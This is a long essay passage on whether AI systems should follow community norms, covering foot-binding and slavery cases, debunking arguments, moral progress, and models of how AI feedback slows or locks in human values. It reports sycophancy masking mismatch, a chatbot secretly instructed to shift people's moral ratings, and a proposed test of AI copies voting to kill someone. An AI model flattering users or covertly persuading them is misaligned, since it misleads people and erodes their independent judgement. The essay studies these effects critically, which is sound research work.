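This is an attractive description of how an assistant should handle manners, humour and religious holidays, but it works less well in a community whose norms harm people.

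Suppose nearly every family in a district binds its daughters' feet, the district can customise its AI assistant, and a mother asks the assistant when to begin. Under contextual grounding, the assistant would treat binding as normal there. Customisation would let the adults who run the district have the assistant approve of it. Adaptation would reinforce whatever parents and matchmakers praise, and a six-year-old girl provides little of the feedback. Three of the four principles therefore favour helping the mother, and the girl's protection depends on the fourth, overlapping authority. China's Manchu rulers were such an authority and did object to foot-binding, though families ignored them. In the United States, the federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in states without slavery to help return people who had escaped from it. Adding authorities therefore raises the chance that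 one will impose a cruel custom as well as the chance that one will forbid it.

Outsiders are even worse off. If a clan of cattle raiders trained an assistant by praising courage and punishing cowardice, the herders they rob would have no part in the training. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate conduct can help a group locally but harm a wider region. They also write that slavery involved behaviour people once considered appropriate, and that "appropriate" does not always mean "morally good".

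They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that some means of living together, such as courts, negotiation and habits of compromise, can be better than others even if no set of values is. They add that pluralist societies often depend on widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, and that whoever supplies the underlying model would keep some basic safeguards in place. These limits would rescue the girl, but the framework gives little guidance on what they should include. Its main aim, to keep conflict from spiralling out of control, is a poor guide to choosing them. Abolishing slavery in the United States took a civil war, and an adviser concerned only with stability might have recommended leaving slavery alone. Leibo and colleagues could reply that a society which shuts millions of people out of its courts and legislatures has already failed at living together.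 This is a good reply, but it relies on a moral judgement about who must be included, whatever the local community thinks.

### "It evolved" and "it is right"

A norm can spread because it has higher cultural fitness than its rivals and still be wrong, as footbinding was. Defenders of tradition might answer that the community's norms deserve obedience because of the long process behind them, but that argument depends on the false premise that norms which spread are right.

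Some philosophers go further and treat the evolutionary origins of our values as a reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad adapt an example from Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument holds that natural selection gave us some or all of our values in a way that likewise leaves us without a reason to hold them.

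The philosopher Sharon Street gave the most influential version in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She directs it at realists, who believe that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the premise that natural selection greatly influenced what people value. For example, nearly everyone thinks they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If we had evolved more like lions, males might have felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and our considered moral judgements would have been different too.

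Realists must then say how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the independent moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our values could match that truth only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda by drifting on the wind and tides. If realists say instead that selection favoured people who could grasp moral truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. Judging that they should help those who had helped them led our ancestors to return favours, which benefited them whether or not the judgement was true. Street considers this alternative simpler and clearer, and thinks it explains more about why we make the particular judgements we do.

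Street argues that we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, together with the facts. If selection distorted all our moral judgements, then when we reflect, we are using distorted judgements to correct other distorted ones.

Her argument concerns genes, which she says influenced our moral judgements only indirectly. People inherit a basic tendency towards the judgement that they ought to repay favours, not the judgement itself. But they teach one another whole norms, along with the reasons for them, so cultural selection can distort moral judgements more directly than natural selection can. It can also be more sensitive to what matters morally. For example, when Maine's zone councils compare trap limits, they consider how the limits affect the people who fish. But a rule can also spread because a rhyme makes it easy to remember, whether or not it does anyone good.

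Realists have answered Street in several ways. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) considers the claim that pleasure is usually good. If the claim is true, evolution could have led us to value something good just by making helpful things pleasant, without our ancestors grasping any moral truth. If it is false, realists have reason to be sceptical about much of what people value, but they can accept that. Skarsaune concludes that Darwin adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced in either case. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the other option, a link between moral attitudes and moral facts, and argues that the main objections to it all fail. Neither reply helps the tracking argument much, because a realist who is confident that pleasure is good can be just as confident that binding a child's feet is wrong, however well the custom survived.

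Street herself responds by giving up realism. She thinks that what is valuable depends on our attitudes, in particular on those that would survive reflection. Her view therefore supports following a society's values at most where people would keep them after reflection, and they might not keep many of their customs. Dale and Saad add that such views are still open to debunking. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief after learning how evolution produced it. On a view like Street's, the facts about evolution are then evidence against the belief.

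Debunking arguments are most useful for AI when they target particular values. If every value is suspect, nobody can say what an AI system should do instead, and even the advice to follow the true moral theory is in doubt. A narrower argument might be that contempt for outsiders spread because contemptuous groups won wars. That would be a reason to give the contempt less weight, and Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure for combining people's preferences might leave out preferences based on it.

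They also warn against AI systems that revise their values too readily. A safe system could become dangerous by accepting a bad debunking argument, whereas accepting even a sound one would not make a dangerous system safe. They tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. To test this, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4, each tuned to a different outlook, fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad has nothing to do with moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. Only the researchers would know that the person was imaginary.

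If each member had a 10% chance of voting for the killing and their errors were independent, all three would do so once in a thousand trials. Three copies of one model probably share many errors, so the real figure could be far closer to one in ten. A rule that favours inaction protects bad customs as well as good ones. A parliament that needed a unanimous vote to abolish slavery would have left it in place if a single member had defended it.

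### Moral change as learning

The rejection of slavery is also the best case for the view that societies can learn about morality. If they can, their present values might have authority because they result from that learning.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave one account of this in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He thinks ethics began as a social technology for dealing with failures of altruism, in which people ignore one another's needs and conflict follows. A change in norms is progress if the new norms deal with these failures better, much as a new plough can be better than an old one. Kitcher's account does not need moral facts independent of human life, so Street's dilemma poses little threat to it. However, a norm can reduce conflict by meeting people's needs or by frightening them into silence, and the account needs a way to avoid counting the second as progress.

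The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell argued in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people's moral capacities respond to their surroundings. When conditions suggest danger, such as epidemics, scarcity or violent rivals, people tend to limit their concern to their own group. Where life is safer, they can extend it to strangers and even to animals. On this account moral progress is real but easy to reverse, which is a problem for an AI system that adopts a society's values however they change. If a society turned against foreigners during an epidemic, the system would adopt that hostility, though nobody had learned anything new about foreigners.

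Over the nineteenth century, the belief that nobody may be enslaved became nearly universal. Elizabeth Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that this change was learning without assuming that our present view is correct. She proposes judging the process that led to the view instead of the view itself. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) argues that reducing bias gives us reason to trust a new norm, and so do what she calls experiments in living, in which people try out a different way of life and see how it goes.

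Societies that ended slavery had to find out what free labour would mean. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people fought over the terms. In each case their participation partly corrected racist beliefs about them and led to more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted on moral arguments alone. The abolitionists were right about slavery, but they lacked knowledge about freedom that freed people had.

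Anyone who uses this method already assumes that freed people's experience matters, because they count freed people's complaints as evidence. This is a much weaker assumption than that slavery is wrong. A slaveholder could accept that workers know how a rule affects them, and would then have to answer their complaints. A more serious limit is that animals, future generations and small children cannot take part in such a contest. The girls whose feet were bound could not either, and relied on adults to end the practice.

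The historian Christopher Brown gives a reason to doubt that moral learning is dependable. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that many civilisations had slavery and some people in them questioned it, but a lasting campaign to abolish it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have arisen. Abolition is still a discovery, because people can learn something true by luck. But Brown's argument counts against trusting whatever values a society happens to have, since for most of history an AI system that followed them would have helped to run a slave economy.

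On Anderson's approach, a norm's authority depends on how people arrived at it. A rule about water has considerable authority if the families who depend on it have argued over it, compared it with the neighbours' rule and kept it. It has hardly any if one family imposed it when taking control of the gate, however old the rule is.

### A presumption in favour of old norms

Even if these objections are right, people often depend on customs they do not understand, as the students in Lille depended on wheel settings they could not explain. Leibo and colleagues think this is even more likely for the norms that govern cooperation in large societies. If so, an AI system that cannot see what a norm is for should not conclude that the norm is useless, and should be slow to advise people to drop it.

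The presumption that a puzzling rule has a hidden benefit can be weighed against the burden of following it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rule brings a benefit worth 100, which makes the expected benefit 20. Keeping the rule makes sense if the burden is 1, as it might be for a ban on whistling at night, but not if it is 50. The 20% should be lower for rules that survived for reasons unrelated to their results, and lower still if the conditions that once suited them have gone. Often the best advice is to try doing without the rule in one place for a year, which is reasonable for whistling but not for a procedure that removes cyanide from food.

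### Why an AI cannot ignore silly rules

Norms are easier to identify than values. A hunter's behaviour may fit many goals, but his neighbours reveal the rule he broke when they complain that he hid his meat. AI systems have also learned a great deal about ordinary norms from text. In 2016, safety researchers worried that a cleaning robot would fail to distinguish sweet wrappers, which it should throw away, from mobile phones, which it should keep. Leibo and colleagues remark that a language model can already identify the phone as the item that probably belongs to someone.

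It is harder to tell which norms matter. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield used the term "silly rules" for rules that have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. A rule about which hat to wear at a funeral would be an example. An engineer might reasonably want an AI system to learn the rule against theft but not the one about hats.

Their simulations suggested that silly rules help members judge whether a group enforces its rules. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that a village punishes 80% of offences or only 20%. In her first year she sees one theft, which the villagers punish, so she is now 80% sure that the village is the stricter kind. If she also sees people break the rule about hats ten times, and the villagers object eight times, the odds that it is the stricter kind rise by a factor of about 4,000. If they had objected only twice,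 the odds would have fallen by the same factor, and she could have left before anyone robbed her. In the simulations, silly rules made groups more stable when enforcement was common and quicker to break up when it was not.

In 2022 Raphael Köster and his colleagues, who included both Hadfields, found another benefit. They used reinforcement learning to train artificial agents that gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry, as families do with konzo and their flour. The agents learned to avoid the berry better when it was taboo and others punished agents for eating it. The group did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra taboo gave agents more practice in punishing offenders, and agents learned to obey the taboos only after others had learned to enforce them.

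Both results depend on assumptions that may fail in a real society. The newcomer's inference works only if people who object to the wrong hat also object to theft, but a village might enforce its rules about hats and still tolerate theft. Köster's agents received a reward for punishing offenders, so the experiment does not explain why anyone would start enforcing a pointless rule.

The results still give an AI system a reason not to dismiss silly rules. If it ignored them, it would misunderstand how the group works, and if it openly broke them, people might conclude that rules in general no longer applied. But this only justifies having some arbitrary rules, not any particular one. A group could abandon a cruel rule and get the same practice in enforcement from a harmless one, such as a rule about hats. It is hard to tell which rules are only silly, though, because, as Leibo and colleagues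 point out, people within a group punish breaches of important and unimportant rules in much the same way.

### An AI that behaves like a newcomer

Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that engineers should not try to load a society's norms into an AI system at all. In her view, norms are the changing result of how people judge and punish one another, so a record of them soon goes out of date. Rules about wearing masks, for example, changed within months during the COVID-19 pandemic. A person who moves to a new country can work out its norms without a list, by watching what people object to and whose opinion settles an argument. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence and wants AI systems to have it.

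Hadfield is equally critical of training an AI system on a written constitution. A phrase such as "due process" is deliberately vague so that it can still apply after changes nobody foresaw, and it guides conduct only because courts decide what it means in each case. Courts have rules about who may speak, what counts as evidence and what happens when judges disagree. An AI system that had only the text would have to guess how the phrase applied to a particular case. She therefore wants AI systems to take part in the exchange of reasons through which people reach such judgements, and to be able to predict the outcome.

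Hadfield's laboratory is testing parts of this idea. In one project, AI agents join an established group, some with instructions to notice what its members punish. The project tests whether the agents with these instructions work out more quickly which authority the group follows, and whether they detect the group's silly rules. Hadfield has also proposed digital institutions that an AI system could consult when it needs a ruling, and juries of ordinary citizens to judge whether its behaviour is acceptable. She presented these as work in progress, so they are not yet evidence that the approach works.

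Hadfield's proposal is a more convincing way to identify norms than a fixed list, because it allows for norms to change. But it does not settle whether an AI system should obey the norms it finds. In Kentucky in 1850, a competent newcomer would soon have learned that people punished anyone who hid a fugitive from slavery. Both slave catchers and the people who hid fugitives relied on that knowledge. When someone asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield replied that this was a different kind of question, for people to decide through their institutions.

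Another member of her audience worried that institutions increasingly run by AI would drift away from what people want. Hadfield answered that aligning AI with human institutions does not require giving it a vote or a seat on a jury. That distinction is important, but it may be hard to maintain if AI systems draft the arguments that juries hear.

### Compared with what?

The tracking argument also depends on society's values being better than the alternatives. Having no values is not really one of those alternatives. Every shared AI system makes some things easy and others hard, as Leibo and colleagues observe, so its design always suits some people better than others. A system that took no position on footbinding but answered every practical question about bandages would be helping parents bind their daughters' feet.

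The other options do well in different cases:

| The AI follows | A private choice, such as what to cook | A harmful custom, such as footbinding | Two villages that both want the same water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its user | Helps the user | Helps the parent | Helps whichever village is using it |
| The local community | May push the user towards local taste | Helps the parent | Favours its own village |
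| Fixed principles | Usually leaves it to the user | Refuses, if a principle covers the case | May be too general to divide the water |
| Several authorities, within fixed limits | Leaves it to the user | Refuses, if a law or limit forbids it | Refers them to a court or council that both accept |

Dale and Saad suggest that what an AI system should aim for depends on how far its effects reach. An assistant that can affect only its user may do as the user prefers, but nobody's personal preferences should direct a system that could shape humanity's whole future. By the same reasoning, local norms are a good default when the people who made them also bear the consequences, but a poor one when the consequences fall on a child, a neighbouring clan or anyone else who had no say.

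Fixed limits can preserve the moral errors of whoever writes them. Limits written in 1850, for example, might have protected slaveholders' property. Anderson's work on abolition suggests a partial remedy, which is to let people challenge the limits that affect them and to revise those limits when the challengers turn out to be right. The limits would then be slow to change rather than permanent. This approach also gives an AI system a reason to protect people's ability to object, even in a community that would prefer not to hear them.

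An AI system can sometimes avoid choosing between a community's customs and its members' interests. A Chinese mother in 1870 who hated footbinding but feared for her daughter's marriage prospects needed other families who would stop the practice at the same time. An assistant that helped her find them would have served what many families wanted while also helping to end the norm they all followed.

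## What happens when AI influences the values it follows

An assistant that helps families give up footbinding together changes their district's values, even if it does only what they ask. If it then learns the district's values to follow them, it learns partly from the effects of its own advice. For this reason, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes alignment as two-way and warns that people may move away from their own ideals through contact with AI.

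Short conversations with a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who works badly, on a nine-point scale. They had secretly instructed a chatbot to persuade people to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. On average, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and neither change had faded two weeks later. However, the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation, but the study is small, and most chatbots have no instructions to change people's morals.

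AI can also shift opinions when nobody intends it to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts without changing their meaning. The resulting posts leaned, for example, towards gun control and against atheism.

A social network can amplify such a bias. Suppose everyone's opinion of a law starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each person gives 20% weight to that starting opinion and 80% to what friends post. If an AI editor moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.9, it shifts the first posts only from 0.50 to 0.54. But people adjust to what they read, and the AI also edits their next posts, so opinion settles at 0.61.

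### Where AI enters cultural evolution

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues use the title phrase to mean culture that machines generate or pass on. They argue that AI now affects cultural variation, transmission and selection at the same time.

Their best evidence on variation comes from the board game Go. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved quickly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Players copied some of its moves and found others that neither they nor the program had used before. AI might likewise suggest a rule for sharing water that no village has thought of, which selection alone could never spread. But every game of Go gives the program a clear result to learn from, and there is no equally clear test of a rule about water.

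Chatbots now do some of the work of teachers and elders in passing on culture. People have used language models to help revive nearly extinct languages. But these models poorly represent communities that have produced little text, so a small community that relied on a chatbot to edit its writing might lose some of what makes it distinctive.

Recommendation systems influence whom people copy. For example, one that suggested accounts to follow on Twitter (now X) mostly benefited users who were already popular. People in turn select among AI systems by choosing which to use and by rating answers during training. Those ratings can favour a system that tells people what they already think.

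### How a record of the past holds people back

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values. In the simplest version, V is the user's present values, M is the AI's picture of them, and E is the set of values that would suit the user's present environment. They change according to two equations:

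rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The AI pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength α, and experience pulls the user towards E at rate w. The AI's picture is a running average of the user's past values, and λ sets how quickly it updates.

Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For M to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the AI's picture trails the user by v/λ. It therefore pulls the user back with a force of αv/λ. The pull of experience has to overcome this and also move the user forward at speed v, so if L is the user's distance behind E, then wL = v + αv/λ. Solving for L gives

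L = (α + λ)v / (λw)

The table uses λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002. Its last column is for a different case, in which E jumps once and then stays constant.

| AI influence α | User's lag behind E | Lag in time steps | Share of a sudden jump still to make up after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | Under 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 37% |

Tomašev and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated whole populations. After an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 was still far from the new optimum when the simulation ended 120 steps later. They call the second population trapped, but "delayed" would be more accurate, because they also prove that the effects of any shock eventually fade.

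Users have little reason to notice the delay. The distance between user and AI is v/λ, or 0.02, whatever α is. In the model, people consult the AI less as this distance grows, but at 0.02 they still consult it 99.8% of the time. A user who is 120 steps behind is therefore as content with the assistant as one 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user, can hide even a large mismatch. At a distance of 0.5, people would normally consult the AI 29% of the time, but they consult it 78% of the time if sycophancy hides 80% of the mismatch's effect. In the basic model, this changes only how often people delegate tasks to the AI, because the strength of its pull, α, doesn't depend on how often they use it. If the pull weakened when people stopped using the AI, as it probably would in reality, sycophancy would also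 make the pull last longer.

Real users may be worse at noticing problems than the model assumes. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to assistants that differed in how helpful they had been, and received no feedback afterwards. Participants noticed that the helpful assistant made fewer errors, but they did not learn to rely less on the others. The assistants were also as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones.

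### Lag, lock-in and sameness

Value lock-in is a state in which a society's values can no longer change, or change only very slowly. A constant lag is a milder problem, because the users' values still change as fast as the environment does, but after a delay.

The outlook is worse if people's values also shape the environment. In an extension of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values, so users whose values change slowly hold institutions back, and slow-changing institutions give users less to adapt to. If institutions adjust to people as fast as people learn from experience, change proceeds at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, even without AI influence. With λ = 0.1, AI influence reduces this to a third of that speed at α = 0.1 and a seventh at α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

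Values can also become less diverse. In the basic model, this happens because people influence one another, not because of AI. If two groups need different values but have strong enough ties, both end up at the average, which suits neither. AI has a similar effect only in extensions of the model. For example, two groups might have no contact and do best at +1 and −1, while a developer trains all their assistants towards fixed values at 0. If the assistants give equal weight to the developer's values and the user's, and α is 0.1, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Assistants that learn from one another's output can also become more alike while their users remain different.

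### Who decides where the optimum is?

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures influence, and they explain in a footnote that this usage is not standard. An assistant that booked exactly the trains its user wanted could be perfectly aligned in the ordinary sense and have an α close to zero. Their theorem that more alignment strength always makes users worse off in a steadily changing environment is therefore about influence, and is not an argument against serving people's wishes accurately.

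The theorem also follows almost directly from giving the AI a record of the user's past values and no information about E. Its influence can then only slow the user down. A real assistant might help people learn about their circumstances, for instance by explaining why badly processed cassava is dangerous. To bring the lag back to 0.04, it would have to double its user's learning rate w if α = 0.1, and raise it sixfold if α = 0.5.

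The more serious difficulty is that the model assumes each environment has an optimal set of values. People disagree about what that optimum is, and about whether fitting the environment makes values good. Hanson's worry about cultural drift relies on a similar assumption, with group survival as the standard. If an epidemic makes hostility to foreigners advantageous, E moves towards hostility, and an assistant that delays its users by 100 steps may benefit both them and the foreigners. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish harmful from useful change, and that attachment to past values can protect people. Without an assumed optimum, the model supports only the narrower conclusion that an AI which pulls people towards their past makes them respond more slowly to everything else, whether or not the response would be an improvement.

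### Testing AI on nine centuries of text

An earlier project took its target from history instead of assuming an optimum. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries they trained two language models to stand in for the people of the time, and used moral questionnaires to summarise each model's values in 19 numbers. They then set three tasks:

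- **PG-Follow:** an AI system sees people's preferences one century at a time and has to match them.
- **PG-Predict:** the system has to come close to the values of later centuries.
- **PG-Coevolve:** the models that stand in for people also learn from the system's answers, so it influences the values it is learning. The score depends on how closely their values then resemble those of later centuries.

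The researchers compared systems that only retrained on each century's preferences with systems that also projected past trends forward. Neither approach was consistently better. On PG-Follow, where scores cannot exceed 9, retraining scored 7.0 and the more elaborate form of projection scored 6.7 under one standard training method. Under another, they scored 4.3 and 6.8. On PG-Coevolve, the elaborate projection came first under the first method, but under the second, projection damaged the system so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. A simpler form of projection did not come first on any task. The researchers call these results exploratory.

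The tests also have weak foundations. Almost all the texts are in English, and the historical models only partly reflect the trends in people's values. Two of the tasks give extra credit for resembling later centuries, although the researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. If someone had built the same tests from Chinese history between the eleventh century and 1835, a system would have scored well by predicting that foot-binding would become more common.

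*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a growing body of work on alignment that adapts over time. It discusses *ProgressGym* alongside a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge an AI system by how well it satisfies different parties over a whole series of decisions. Tianyi Qiu, who led the *ProgressGym* project, later studied the feedback between people and AI more directly.

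### When everyone teaches the same AI

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. In their model, users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes private measurements, tells a shared AI what they believe, and receives the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. The users treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

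Suppose there are 100 users, the AI gives each user's reported confidence a weight of 0.1, and users give the AI's confidence the same weight. If every user reports one unit of confidence, the AI adds up ten, and each user gets one unit back. At this point the loop exactly sustains itself. With weights of 0.12, every round trip multiplies the old confidence by 1.44, and new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate, soon count for almost nothing. In general, beliefs lock in when

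number of users × AI's weight on users × users' weight on AI > 1

The theorem implies that the final belief will almost certainly be wrong, but it doesn't give the size of the error. If 100 users make independent errors and the two weights are equal, the error that becomes fixed is at most about a tenth of one user's typical error. The danger is much greater when people start with the same mistake, as families who bound their daughters' feet may have done. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these would work against lock-in.

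They also ran a simulation in which 100 artificial agents repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On four political and social questions, the agents converged on views near one end of the scale. But the same language model played both the agents and the authority, and the agents never received new evidence, so the simulation could not show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

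The evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what people wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In all three cases they could examine, the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of either model. They regard this as early evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time. What people ask a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. They may discuss fewer moral topics with a new version simply because it is more useful for other work.

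### Conventions that no person chose

AI systems can also develop conventions among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted the naming game that Centola and colleagues had used to study tipping points. They put 24 copies of a language model in a group, had each pair try to pick the same letter, and gave each copy a record of only its last five rounds. They tested four models, and with each one the groups settled on a single letter.

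Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual copies had no initial preference. With one model and two letters, Q and M, a copy with no history picked each about half the time. The bias appeared after rounds in which partners disagreed. One sequence of disagreements led copies to choose M 85% of the time, but the same sequence with the letters swapped led them to choose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one copy in isolation would therefore not reveal which convention a population of copies would adopt.

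These populations also had very different tipping points. Depending on the model and the letter, overturning a convention took a committed group of between 2% and 67% of the population. In one model's populations, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed opponents. The letters had no meaning, so these figures are weak evidence about norms that matter to people, but they are a good reason not to assume that the 25% tipping point Centola and colleagues found will apply to AI agents.

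*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents can also develop more demanding norms, about punishing those who fail to punish others. This human-like punishment is less surprising than it looks, because the agents learned from human writing. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents decide how much to give one another over ten generations. Cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among copies of GPT-4o in the same game, so the payoffs alone do not predict the norms that such agents adopt.

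The conventions that people and AI agents form together may depend on how many agents there are. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents in groups of 24 to agree on a description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds. With three agents, the group agreed more closely than a group of people alone, and on terms that came mostly from people. When agents made up a third or half of the group, agreement was weaker. At three-quarters, agreement was strong again, but the agents' language dominated. The human-led group used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led one used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

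People in the group with the most agents were less satisfied with the final description than people in the group with the fewest. They had adopted it largely because it had become the group's usual language. The group with the most agents had only six people, and Chen and colleagues used a single family of models, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. The result still suggests that a strong consensus in a group of people and agents is poor evidence of what the people want. An AI system that learned norms from such a group could mistake other agents' habits for human values.

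### Comparing the remedies

In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, the simplest way to reduce the user's lag is to have the AI update faster. With α = 0.5, raising the AI's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.08. They note that rapid adjustment could also make the system swing back and forth. Such a system would also adopt a surge of hostility as quickly as it would a moral discovery.

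Their more ambitious proposal is to weaken the AI's influence and speed up its learning whenever the user falls far behind changes in the environment. Both changes are needed, because an AI with an outdated picture would pull the user back as soon as its influence returned. But the AI would have to know how far the user is from the optimum, which is the point in dispute, and if it knew that, it could simply tell the user.

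In the model of Qiu and colleagues, a shared AI that gives more weight to its users' beliefs strengthens the feedback loop, so learning more from users can make matters worse. The two models are compatible, since one concerns how quickly an AI updates and the other how much weight it gives to its users' beliefs. A shared AI should therefore respond quickly to what people find out for themselves and discount opinions that it taught them. This is hard in practice because an AI can rarely tell from people's messages where their opinions came from.

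Deliberately maintaining diversity would keep alternatives available for comparison. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest choosing varied training data and designing recommendation systems to promote varied content. Giving each person or community a separate assistant would also weaken the loop. With one user per AI, beliefs lock in only if the two weights multiply to more than 1, whereas with 100 users, weights just above 0.1 each are enough. The assistants would have to avoid learning from one another, and each could still keep its own user tied to past views. Diversity is also a drawback where people need to coordinate, such as on the road.

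Limits on AI influence require the least knowledge of which values are right. They could include restricting the share of AI agents in a discussion, forbidding hidden persuasion, and telling people when they are talking to an AI. In groups where AI agents made up at most half the members, people were less willing to adopt a description they thought came from an AI, so disclosure gave them some protection. This resistance disappeared when agents made up three-quarters of the group, which suggests that disclosure works best together with a limit on the share of agents.

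A platform may also be able to remove a particular bias. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts, they found that it supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced this to one guideline in X's instructions. Outsiders need to be able to check, because a company can add such guidelines as well as delete them.

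Limits on an AI's influence have a downside when the AI is right. For example, a family that eats badly processed cassava would benefit from an assistant that argued hard for longer soaking. A sensible rule would let the AI present evidence that people can check, but limit how much it can repeat their own opinions back to them with added authority.

Companies that run chatbots could measure how much these remedies matter. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments. A company could, for example, keep a random tenth of its users on the old version for six months after an update. If the variety of moral views fell equally in both groups, the new version would probably not be the cause. Outsiders could also run randomised experiments, using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.
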